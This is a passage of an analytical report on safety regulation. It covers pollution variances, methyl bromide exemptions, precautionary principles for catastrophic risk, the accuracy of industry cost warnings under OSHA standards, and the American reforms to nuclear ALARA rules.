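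Union Electric kept getting more time. In March 1978, a federal district court barred EPA, at least temporarily, from enforcing the sulphur limits while the company sought another variance from the state, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1978). Missouri's plan had aimed to meet the air standards in St Louis by July 1975, but a compliance schedule in CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations (*§ 52.1335*) gave the company's Labadie plant until March 1984 to comply with two state pollution rules.

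Exemptions can last even longer. Methyl bromide is a fumigant that kills pests in soil and stored goods but damages the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, with an exemption for "critical" uses. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* requires a government to find that losing methyl bromide for the use would cause "a significant market disruption", and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Users must also do everything feasible to minimise the amount they need and release, and developed countries must show that they have research programmes to develop and introduce substitutes.

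According to Health Canada (2024), Canada prohibited the manufacture, import and export of methyl bromide from January 2005, except for critical uses and a few others, such as quarantine treatment. The United States relied heavily on the critical-use exemption. Its request for 2009 was 19.5% of its 1991 baseline and covered 15 crops or uses, including tomatoes and strawberries, according to EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. Growers gradually found other methods, and EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names ginger, tobacco, golf courses and pistachios among the uses that no longer qualified.

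The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025 to treat strawberry runners, the shoots from which growers raise new plants. Canada promised not to ask for any in 2026. In June 2025, Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* reported that Canada had cancelled the use of methyl bromide to treat soil before planting.

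The critical-use test brings economic feasibility back into what looks like an outright ban. In one respect it is more generous than OSHA's rule, because a grower only has to face serious market disruption, not the collapse of the industry. But the exemption covers a limited amount for a limited time, and the government requesting it must show that people are looking for a substitute. An industry that cannot afford an OSHA standard has no comparable duty to work toward affording it later. Phasing out a fumigant this way took about twenty years, which may be acceptable for a harm that builds up slowly but would be a poor way to deal with a danger that could kill everyone at once.

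### When safety outweighs the activity

Keating (2003), in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*, begins his case for strict safety rules with a gap in the law of compensation. When a company negligently kills someone, American courts may make it pay for the family's losses, but not for what the victim's life was worth to the victim. The threat of lawsuits therefore does least to deter the worst injury, so regulators have to require precautions in advance.

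This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not show that the regulation should ignore cost. A regulator using the cost-benefit rule could correct the same gap by including the value of the victim's life. Keating also argues that the diseases covered by these laws are avoidable as well as irreparable, since nobody would get brown lung if society gave up milling cotton. In an industry that is large and old enough, some people are certain to be injured, so society is deciding how many people will suffer for the benefit of others. Keating thinks it is a mistake to call any such number "optimal", as if their injuries were just another cost.

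Keating's principle that only a burden of comparable importance can excuse a significant risk gives a fairly clear test for closure. A dangerous activity should close if people would lose only money or convenience by giving it up, but perhaps not if they would lose their health. This would explain why he can defend both a safe-level rule for pesticide residue and a feasibility rule for oil refining.

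The statutes distinguish less clearly between essential and dispensable activities. The Clean Air Act's standards apply both to power stations that keep hospitals running and to factories whose loss would matter little. Much of the distinction comes from exceptions, such as the postponement for plants essential to public health. A safe-level rule with well-designed exceptions therefore comes quite close to what Keating's principle requires. Without those exceptions, the rule could close an activity whose loss would be worse than the danger.

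### Principles for catastrophic risks

These laws mostly deal with harms that regulators can observe and count, but people may not know how likely a catastrophe is until it happens. This worry is behind calls to halt development of the most advanced AI, and philosophers and lawyers have proposed several principles for such cases.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited use of "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, Gardiner would apply it only under these conditions:

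- The people deciding have no information about the probabilities of the outcomes, or have good reason to give it very little weight.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic, so that they respond only to credible threats.

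Suppose a new pesticide would save farmers $5bn a year but might wipe out pollinating insects across the world and cause a famine. Scientists consider the mechanism credible but cannot estimate the probability of a famine. If society bans the pesticide, the worst outcome is that food costs slightly more. The case meets all four conditions, so Gardiner's principle supports the ban. It would not if scientists had good evidence that the chance of a famine was 1 in a trillion, because they could then estimate the probability.

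Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who generally favours cost-benefit analysis, has proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harm. Where regulators can estimate the probability, he wants them to take the full expected loss seriously, even if a catastrophe is unlikely. He thinks they should count the social disruption that would follow, and may reasonably pay something extra as insurance. Where they cannot estimate the probability, he thinks it can make sense to eliminate the worst possibility, provided that it is much worse than the worst result of the alternative and that eliminating it does not itself impose extremely heavy losses.

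In his 2015 book on the precautionary principle, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the principle gives regulators no definite guidance until they specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence they need and how they will respond. One version might require a ban wherever scientists can describe a plausible mechanism by which an activity would cause a catastrophe. Steel's test of proportionality is that the response should match the severity of the threat and the strength of the evidence for it, which he breaks into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

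Steel treats closure as a last resort. If farmers could protect pollinators by spraying only after flowering, a ban would fail the efficiency requirement. Cost matters here only in choosing between adequate precautions, as in Justice Brennan's example of the five respirators, and does not excuse a company from taking one.

### Dangerous precautions

Sunstein is also one of the best-known critics of broader precautionary principles. He argues that they forbid every option, because every option carries risks. If the pesticide were the only defence against a fungus that could destroy the world's rice crop, either using it or banning it might cause a famine.

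None of the three principles would then support a ban. A ban would no longer guarantee the acceptable minimum that Gardiner requires. Sunstein's condition would fail because the two worst outcomes are about equally bad. Steel's consistency requirement would rule out the ban if the evidence about the fungus is as strong as the evidence about the insects. Regulators would have to look for a less drastic measure, such as keeping the pesticide in reserve for an outbreak.

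So a carefully stated principle does not contradict itself, but it supports closure in fewer cases. It also gives the activity's defenders a reason to invent disasters. They might say that a ban would bankrupt farmers, who would then elect an extremist, who would start a nuclear war. Steel's approach sensibly requires the same standard of evidence for harm from the precaution as for harm from the activity, so a speculative chain of events should not be enough to justify either closing an industry or keeping it open.

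### Very small probabilities

A large enough loss can seem to justify any precaution, however unlikely the loss. Suppose an industrial process has a 1-in-10-billion chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. That is an average of 0.8 deaths a year, and preventing them is worth about $11m at the Department of Transportation's value of a life. This would justify a modest precaution but not the closure of a major industry. If the analyst also counts a quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the average rises to 100,000 lives a year, worth $1.4 trillion, and the same probability could justify closing almost any industry.

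Gardiner and Steel avoid some of these results by requiring a credible threat or a plausible mechanism. But this requirement only tests the quality of the evidence, and scientists might have excellent evidence for a danger that is extremely unlikely. Gardiner's principle would not apply in that case because the probability is known. Regulators would again have to calculate expected losses and decide how to count future people.

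A legislature could instead set a probability below which it will not require closure, much as HSE does for accidents that could kill 50 or more people. This prevents the largest possible death tolls from dominating every decision, though a reasonable limit for 50 deaths would be far too lax for 8 billion. The legislature would also need an estimate of the probability. Where nobody can produce one and the mechanism is credible, following the precautionary principles means giving up some activities that would have turned out to be harmless. That seems acceptable if the benefits are as small as Gardiner's second condition requires, but many of the activities people most want to protect have much larger benefits.

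### Lives that depend on the activity

Powell's worry about electricity in St Louis applies to any activity that keeps people alive. Suppose a factory makes a medicine that saves 200 lives a year, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 10,000 people living nearby, or ten deaths a year on average. If nobody else can make the medicine, closing the factory would cause 200 deaths a year and prevent ten. If other manufacturers could replace 99% of the supply, closing it would cause two deaths a year and prevent ten.

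This comparison doesn't require putting a price on a life. Breyer's reading of the Clean Air Act allows it, because he would let EPA consider whether a standard improves health overall. Keating's principle allows it too, since the patients need the medicine as urgently as the neighbours need protection. But a count of lives leaves out how the danger is distributed. Each neighbour faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of death every year, ten times HSE's limit for members of the public, and may get nothing in return. Before asking them to accept this risk, the company should at least have to move the factory or help them move away, just as Lord Reid would have made a dangerous cricket club find another ground.

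Closure can also be temporary. A government can reopen a factory once engineers have found a safer process, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. This is a strong argument for closing the factory while the danger is still unclear. However, deaths caused by the closure are also irreversible, and 2,000 patients would die if it lasted ten years and there was no other supplier.

If an accident at the factory could kill everyone in the world, the patients would be in danger along with the neighbours. The ten-year closure would then prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it removed a chance of human extinction greater than 1 in 4 million.

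## How accurate industry warnings of ruin have been

A regulator applying a survival limit has to predict whether a safety rule would ruin an industry, and much of its evidence comes from the companies that would have to pay. These companies know their plants better than regulators do, but they benefit if the regulator overestimates the cost. In the best-studied cases, their warnings were usually far too pessimistic. Regulators' cost forecasts were often too high as well.

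### The vinyl chloride warnings

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic used in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In January 1974, the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. Within a year, the industry's known death toll had risen to 13.

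In his decision in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), retired Supreme Court justice Tom Clark described the industry's earlier conduct as "continued procrastination". He explained that Dow Chemical had recommended a limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) of air in 1961, but the industry kept its limit of 500. OSHA imposed 50 ppm as an emergency measure in April 1974. Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry's trade association reported the same cancer in mice at that level. OSHA then proposed that workers should have no detectable exposure, measured by a method sensitive to about 1 ppm.

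The vinyl chloride industry claimed that 2.2 million jobs would disappear if companies stopped making products from the chemical, according to *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) in the Washington Post. A vice president of Tenneco, a large manufacturer, called the proposal "unrealistic and impossible" and said it would take two to three years and at least $10m to reach even five times the proposed level. A witness for Hooker Chemical, identified in the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote* as Raymond Abramowitz, testified that the company could not run its plants under the proposal and predicted at least 50,000 job losses.

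The figure of 2.2 million was an estimate of the jobs that would be lost in a complete shutdown, but it was not evidence that the standard would cause one. The Labor Department disputed that the standard would do so, though it accepted that higher prices might threaten some marginal firms.

Companies were less pessimistic among themselves. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a trade association called any limit below 50 ppm "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". But at an industry meeting in May 1974, members generally thought they could meet an average of about 25 ppm, and some were thinking of 10 or 15, according to the meeting notes (*Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting*, 1974). Part of the difference may reflect what companies had learned since the emergency limit took effect.

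OSHA's consultant, Foster D. Snell, which gathered its information mainly by visiting plants and companies, was also pessimistic. It doubted that engineering could bring average exposure below 2 to 5 ppm in vinyl chloride plants or 10 to 15 ppm in PVC plants. It expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise by about 4% at 2 to 5 ppm but by 72% at the "no detectable" level. It estimated the total cost at about $1bn, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

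### The court's decision and what compliance cost

In October 1974, OSHA set the limit for workplace exposure to vinyl chloride at 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours. It admitted that no manufacturer was known to have reached that level and that every forecast was "essentially conjectural", but it believed that companies would eventually achieve 1 ppm in most jobs most of the time. Employers had to use engineering controls as far as feasible and supply respirators where those fell short.

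The manufacturers sued, and the Second Circuit upheld the standard in January 1975. Clark wrote that they needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". They had also called the 50 ppm limit impossible, then made large improvements within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several PVC plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in a few months. Many companies had yet to take obvious steps, and some still sent workers inside the reactors to chip off residue that others removed with machinery or high-pressure water.

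Clark also held that OSHA could require companies to develop new technology, an approach known as technology forcing. He also took into account that respirators could protect workers if engineering failed, and that companies could ask OSHA to amend the standard if they could not comply for reasons beyond their control.

The industry's lawyer, Jerome Heckman, thought the deaths had made Clark unwilling to consider the legal arguments properly. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) also noted that the opinion strongly emphasized the danger to workers. The criticism has some merit, because Clark wrote very little about whether companies could afford the controls, but his prediction about the technology proved correct.

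OSHA had allowed up to seven years for the engineering work, but the main producers complied in about 18 months. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they repaired leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated more of the process, mostly as OSHA had expected. A trade-press feature, *PVC makers move to mop up monomer emissions*, describes cleaning devices that a Georgia-Pacific plant in Louisiana moved from one reactor to the next. OSHA had not foreseen a new "stripping" process, which reached the market within a year. The process lowered exposure, improved production and earned its developers licensing income.

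The industry spent $228m to $278m, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate. It lost some production capacity but showed little evidence of financial strain or difficulty supplying customers.

Heckman (1981), in *Regulatory Status of Polyvinyl Chloride, 1980*, argued that the predicted shutdown might have happened if OSHA had not softened its proposal. The final standard replaced "no detectable level" with 1 ppm and let workers wear light cartridge masks instead of cumbersome air-hose equipment. The masks may well have mattered, especially while companies were rebuilding their plants. But the proposed measuring method could only detect levels down to about 1 ppm, so the new limit was not much looser. The industry ended up meeting the 1 ppm limit even though, by Heckman's own account, it had said that 10 ppm was the lowest level it could live with.

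### Cotton dust and modernisation

OSHA also greatly overestimated the cost of its cotton dust standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1981. It expected textile mills to spend $280.3m a year in 1982 dollars, including the yearly share of their investment in equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment put actual spending at $82.8m, about 30% of the forecast.

OSHA based its cost estimate on mills adding enclosures, ventilation and filters to their old machines, although it had discussed the possibility that they would modernise instead. Many mills did rebuild or replace their machines, because they were already under pressure from foreign competitors. The new equipment ran faster, needed fewer workers, made better cloth and produced less dust, so mills got much of their dust control from an investment that also paid for itself in other ways. OSHA had also overestimated the number of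 workers exposed.

The low figure depends partly on treating most of the new machinery as a business investment rather than a cost of the standard, so it does not show that every industry could have matched it. A mill that had just bought machines, or could not borrow to replace them, would have gained much less from modernising. Still, there were only modest signs of the financing problems predicted for smaller mills.

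Some claims of infeasibility were right. Researchers who studied the textile industry again in the early 1980s found no new controls that would have made the union's proposed limit of 100 micrograms widely achievable in yarn making.

### Forecasts for eight workplace rules

The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed eight OSHA rules, including those on vinyl chloride and cotton dust. It used published case studies for three and commissioned new research on the other five, sometimes examining only the industry where compliance was hardest. The table covers the five health standards among the eight rules. Its costs are totals for vinyl chloride and lead and yearly figures for the rest.

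| Standard | Industry examined | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | Vinyl chloride and PVC producers | About $1bn | $228m–278m |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | Textile mills | $280.3m | $82.8m |
| Lead, 1978 | Smelters that recycle lead | $150m | No more than $20m |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 | Hospitals | $23.7m | Somewhat above forecast |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 | Metal foundries | $11.4m | $6.0m |

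The industries' own predictions were less accurate than those of OSHA or its consultant. In six of the eight cases, companies or their representatives argued that compliance would be unworkable. Five of those six industries then complied without serious difficulty, and very few companies left those industries mainly because of the new rules. For example, owners of grain elevators and mills predicted that a 1987 rule on explosive dust would cause closures. Nearly five years after the compliance deadline, few if any elevators or mills had closed because of it.

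OSHA did better at judging feasibility than at predicting costs. Its judgment of technological feasibility was right in seven cases and unclear in one, and its judgment of economic feasibility was right in six. It was wrong about a 1988 rule that allowed factories to use an electronic sensor to start power presses. OSHA expected productivity savings of about $182m a year, but hardly any factories adopted the sensor. The rule required an outside body to certify each system, and none wanted to do so because of the risk of lawsuits.

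Eight rules are too few to establish a typical error. The sample favoured controversial and expensive rules, which makes it a fairly demanding test of whether OSHA's rules ruin industries. But the office found surprisingly little systematic evidence about the effects of OSHA's other standards.

### Unit costs and total costs

A forecast can be roughly right about the price of a control and still be badly wrong about an industry's total spending. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to install ventilation at $1m each, or $100m in total. Ventilation turns out to cost $1.5m, but only 20 factories install it. The other 80 switch to a safer material for $250,000 each. The industry spends $50m, half the forecast, even though ventilation cost more than expected.

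OSHA considerably underestimated what ventilation would cost the foundries that used it to meet the formaldehyde limit, but most foundries instead bought resins that released less formaldehyde. For ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, OSHA estimated the price of the main controls reasonably accurately. Total spending was higher than expected, partly because about three-quarters of hospitals reduced exposure well below the legal limit. Some did so because managers feared that workers would sue.

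*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with outcomes for more than two dozen environmental and workplace rules. Regulators overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them. But for most EPA and OSHA rules, they overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. The difference came largely from misjudging how much effect a rule would have, including how many companies would obey it. When fewer companies obey a rule than expected, it costs less but also prevents less harm.

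OSHA has a legal reason to assume that firms will use expensive methods to comply, because it must defend its feasibility findings in court, where evidence about established equipment is much stronger than a prediction about innovation. If an industry can afford the established method, a cheaper invention only makes compliance easier. But the same caution can produce a weak standard if OSHA concludes that established methods cannot meet a stricter one. OSHA recognised that ethylene oxide still posed a significant risk at 1 ppm. It chose that limit because instruments could not reliably measure lower levels, but better instruments appeared soon afterwards.

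In a 2004 paper for the Center for Progressive Regulation, Driesen claims more broadly that companies usually spend less than agencies predict, because even those that do not innovate shop around for cheaper equipment. Consistent with this, EPA overestimated capital costs for pulp and paper mills, but the hospitals are an exception, and low spending is not always good.

### Lead smelters and the rules nobody tested

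The lead standard is the strongest counterexample. OSHA cut the limit for airborne lead from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50 and gave smelters that recycle lead, mainly from old batteries, five years to comply through engineering controls. OSHA was relying partly on new smelting technology. The only American recycling smelter to use the most promising process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and the main alternative was still undeveloped in 1994.

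The price of lead fell sharply after 1979, and new EPA rules added to smelters' costs. Many small smelters closed. The Office of Technology Assessment could not attribute these closures to OSHA alone, but it thought many more would have closed if smelters had spent as much as OSHA forecast.

Lead plants spent far less than predicted because they mostly did not comply. By 1994, most still had not met even the old limit of 200 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. They relied on respirators, protective clothing and better hygiene, and OSHA's inspectors tolerated slow progress on engineering controls. Lead levels in workers' blood still fell considerably, so the standard had some benefit. But the gap between the predicted $150m and the $20m spent is poor evidence that the original warnings were wrong, because the industry never paid for the controls in dispute.

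Losses elsewhere were milder. Heckman acknowledged that the vinyl chloride standard would eventually close some plants, and a few foundries may have closed because of the formaldehyde rule. Reviews that rely on surveys of surviving companies can also miss those that closed or moved production abroad.

Another problem is that all eight rules had already passed OSHA's feasibility test. OSHA set looser cotton dust limits for weaving than for yarn making, partly on economic grounds, and set none for cotton gins. Later reviews could not record whether the rules OSHA did not adopt would have ruined those industries. The good results therefore show that OSHA rarely approved a ruinous standard, but not that ruinous standards are rare. Vinyl chloride is especially informative because OSHA adopted that standard against its own consultant's advice.

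### The burden of proof and the deadline

Regulators should give little weight to a company's warning unless it comes with evidence that others can check. The company can best supply plant-level costs, results from controls it has tried and reasons cheaper alternatives would fail. Without this information, the regulator should be able to rely on its own reasonable estimates, as the Supreme Court allowed when the cotton industry kept its data confidential.

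Forecast errors vary too much for regulators to cut every estimate by three-quarters. Suppose OSHA expects a standard to cost 20% of an industry's profit, twice the level at which it looks more closely. The true cost would be about 5% if the error were as large as for vinyl chloride, but slightly more than 20% if the industry resembled the hospitals. The regulator needs to know which cheaper methods are likely to work, and should be more cautious if compliance depends on one unproven technology, as it largely did for the smelters.

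Phased deadlines can replace some of this guesswork with experience. Goodrich's measurements after a few months were better evidence than any forecast made before companies had tried to reduce exposure. A regulator could set a final limit, add interim limits to check companies' progress, and require temporary protection such as respirators straight away. It could then give more time to a company that had tried the available controls and could document why they failed.

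When a distant deadline has no interim limits, regulators learn late whether the schedule was realistic. The vinyl chloride producers needed less than a quarter of the time OSHA allowed, while the smelters were still far from compliance more than fifteen years after OSHA issued the lead standard. With interim limits, OSHA could have tightened the vinyl chloride schedule and would have had to confront the smelters' problem much sooner.

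## Nuclear power and the charge that an open-ended duty prices out an industry

An employer that meets an OSHA exposure limit has usually done what the standard requires. The operator of a nuclear plant must meet the legal limits on radiation and also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), however far below the limits they already are. Critics say this duty never ends and has made reactors too expensive to build. There is good evidence that British regulators tightened their targets without new evidence of danger, but much less that ALARA is the main reason reactors cost so much.

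### A duty with no safe dose

ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is completely harmless. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, led by the economist John Fingleton for the British government, gives the usual estimate that each millisievert (mSv) of radiation dose adds about 0.005% to a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer (Fingleton, 2025). The table applies that figure to some familiar doses.

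| Source of dose | Dose | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| British regulators' target for the public, per year | 0.02 mSv | 1 in 1 million |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 mSv | 1 in 250,000 |
| Legal limit for the public, per year | 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average exposure in Britain, per year | 2.7 mSv | 1 in 7,400 |
| Average exposure in Cornwall, per year | 8.3 mSv | 1 in 2,400 |
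| British legal limit for workers, per year | 20 mSv | 1 in 1,000 |
| American legal limit for workers, per year | 50 mSv | 1 in 400 |

Cornwall's average radiation dose can exceed the public limit because the limit covers only doses from regulated activities, and most of Cornwall's radiation comes from natural radon gas.

Scientists find it hard to measure the effect of very low doses of radiation because cancer is common and has many other causes. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes two large, continuing studies of radiation workers. The studies' results so far support a linear relationship between total dose and some cancers, even at low doses. Nobody has established a threshold below which the risk is zero.

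Some advocates of nuclear power reject the no-threshold model of radiation harm. In *Strength of Association*, Hargraves prefers an alternative by the reactor designer Jack Devanney, in which the body repairs radiation damage as long as the dose arrives slowly. Hargraves would allow people 2 mSv a day, or 730 mSv a year. If the no-threshold model is right, one year at that rate would give a person about a 1-in-27 chance of a fatal cancer.

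The no-threshold model does not by itself require endless spending. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose system most countries follow, includes "taking into account economic and societal factors" in its definition of ALARA, so an operator can weigh a precaution's cost against the dose it avoids. In its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, according to *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026). One rem is 10 mSv, so at Fingleton's risk figure that value equals about $10m per death prevented, close to the usual American value of a statistical life.

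Suppose extra shielding would spare 50 workers 0.1 rem each per year, a total of 5 person-rem valued at $26,000. If the shielding costs $100,000 a year, the operator can reasonably leave it out. Applied this way, ALARA is a cost-benefit rule with a stopping point. It becomes open-ended if regulators ignore the cost, or if they consider a precaution "reasonable" whenever the operator can afford it.

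### The ratchet argument

Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) centres its case against ALARA on affordability, and a 2021 review by the writer Jason Crawford brought the argument to a wider audience. Suppose nuclear electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour and its cheapest competitor costs $80. A regulator who equates "reasonable" with "affordable" can demand precautions that add $20. If engineers then save $10, the regulator can demand $10 more. Nuclear power never becomes cheaper than its competitors, and nobody gains by making it more efficient.

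In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that "regulatory ratcheting" quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant between the early 1970s and early 1980s, after adjusting for inflation.

Devanney's argument amounts to an objection to the feasibility rule. In the invented industry described earlier, doubling the profit obliged companies to spend $100m on a control that saved one life. OSHA's version applies only where there is a significant risk, whereas ALARA applies to any dose. The feasibility rule also protects only the industry that already exists, so existing reactors could survive a requirement that made it pointless to build new ones.

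Neither country's law officially works this way. Under HSE guidance, British inspectors may not consider what a company can afford. In the United States, petitioners asked the NRC in 2015 to abandon ALARA and the no-threshold model. Nuclear News reports that the agency refused, explaining that operators must take reasonable measures, not every possible one. A separate American rule from the 1980s allows the NRC to order improvements beyond those needed for adequate protection at an existing plant only if they add substantially to safety and justify their cost.

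But regulators might not apply a rule as written. The NRC now says people have come to interpret ALARA as requiring lower doses "without a reasonable stopping point", by any available method, however little it achieves.

Fingleton found a different kind of ratchet in Britain, in which good performance became the new minimum. When regulators revised their safety principles in 2006, they lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear safety regulator, acknowledges that its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. ONR gets its target of 0.02 mSv for the public by combining HSE's one-in-a-million risk threshold with the no-threshold model.

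Officially, inspectors use these targets only to decide when to stop asking for more, but Fingleton argues that both companies and inspectors treat them as goals. He says the same happens with "relevant good practice", where the newest plant's design can become the standard for the next one even if the danger is no greater.

One of his examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Some inspectors wanted it to meet the 30cm limit on lifting spent fuel used at Sizewell B, a reactor with a fundamentally different design. One way to comply would have required a 230-metre ramp. Regulators eventually accepted the original design, but only after the company had spent considerable time and money on alternatives.

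This evidence supports the charge that standards can tighten without good reason, but it does not show that they tighten whenever nuclear power becomes more profitable, which Devanney's argument requires.

### Why reactors became expensive

The most detailed study of American nuclear construction costs points mainly to problems other than radiation limits. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down five decades of cost data by component. "Soft" costs, such as engineering services and supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in during an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulations. Labour productivity at recent plants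 was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry expected.

These categories cannot be cleanly divided into regulatory and non-regulatory costs. Nuclear quality rules create some of the work for engineers and supervisors, and a late safety requirement can force builders to redo finished work. Delay also adds interest costs. A company that has borrowed $5bn at 8% pays $400m in interest for each extra year before the plant sells electricity. Cohen was therefore right that regulation can cost far more than the equipment it requires.

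Poor management can cause the same delays. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, builders started two reactors before the detailed design was complete, then struggled with faulty prefabricated sections and an inexperienced workforce. The reactors were about seven years late and cost more than $30bn, over twice the original estimate.

ALARA is also a small part of American nuclear regulation. It mostly concerns the radiation people receive during normal operation, while separate rules on accidents require the containment building and emergency cooling. Nuclear News reports that the NRC expects its proposal to drop ALARA and relax related rules to save the industry only $9.53m a year. Even if all of that went to the 94 operating power reactors, it would be about $100,000 a year each. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, called the savings "quite small". Companies designing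 new reactors could benefit more, but the estimate gives little reason to think ALARA is what makes existing ones expensive.

Britain's ALARP duty is a more plausible cause of high costs, because it covers accidents as well as routine exposure. The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* attributes much of the British industry's collapse to ALARP. It cites some 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset, and reports that the same design cost 27% less in France and 53% less in Finland.

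The comparison suggests that Britain has a particular problem, but a count of design changes does not show how many ALARP required or what they cost. The Finnish reactor was hardly a success either. Its construction began in 2005, and it started regular operation in 2023, about fourteen years late.

International comparisons also make it unlikely that ALARA alone prices out nuclear power, because countries around the world have adopted it. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016) that costs rose sharply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. Jonathan Koomey and other critics objected that the study left out interest during construction, a large part of a delayed plant's cost. Including interest would make slow construction look even more expensive, but would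 not explain why cost trends differed so much between countries with the same basic radiation principle.

Fingleton considers regulation central to Britain's high nuclear costs, but not their only cause. He also blames slow government decisions and near-monopoly companies that have little reason to control spending or challenge regulators. The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform* quotes his criticism of companies for using custom-made bolts and cranes when they could have bought standard ones. A less demanding safety duty would not by itself solve these problems.

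### The American reforms

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump called both ALARA and the no-threshold model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider them. He also told the agency to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses that it would treat as safe. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA by July 2026.

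The NRC accepted only part of this programme. On 1 July 2026, it announced a proposal to remove ALARA from its regulations, arguing that it can add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit (NRC, 2026). But the agency kept the no-threshold model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. Kriha and colleagues think this makes the proposal easier to defend in court, since the NRC had reached the same conclusion after a long review that ended in 2021.

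The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", under which operators take more precautions as doses get closer to the limits. As they do now, workers would need training if they expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year, and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. Operators could ignore projected public doses below 0.25 mSv and use cost-benefit analysis above that.

The proposal keeps the basic figures for the dose limits but makes several of them easier to exceed, although the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the limits "remain unchanged".

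| | Existing rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's yearly dose | 50 mSv, with a special process for exceeding it | 50 mSv, or up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year total is no more than 250 mSv |
| Public's yearly dose | 1 mSv, or up to 5 mSv with permission | 1 mSv, or more with permission and no fixed upper cap |
| Yearly dose from a plant's emissions | 0.1 mSv | 0.25 mSv, or a higher figure below 1 mSv if the operator can justify it on cost |

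According to the NRC, raising the emissions figure would increase the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 cases per 100 people. The higher level is a yearly risk of about 1 in 80,000. This is well below the 1 in 10,000 that HSE considers unacceptable for the public, but above the 1 in 1 million at which it usually requires no further action.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, supports the decision to keep the no-threshold model but thinks that decision undermines the rest of the proposal. If every dose carries some risk, he argues, letting workers and the public receive more radiation will cause more cancer "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026)).

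Lyman is right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on what operators do. Existing plants could keep their current programmes, and Nieh expects few major changes there. He expects the benefits to come from new reactors, whose designers would know how much shielding they need. If new reactors have less shielding, both the savings and the doses could be larger than experience at existing plants suggests.

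Health physicists have raised more specific objections. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favours a graded approach but thinks individual monitoring should begin at 1 mSv, not 5 mSv. She also worries that workers could exceed the annual limit without anyone considering their lifetime dose, and that employers might reward them for accepting more radiation. Bahadori warns that higher emissions would make it harder for the industry to rebut claims that its plants harm people living nearby.

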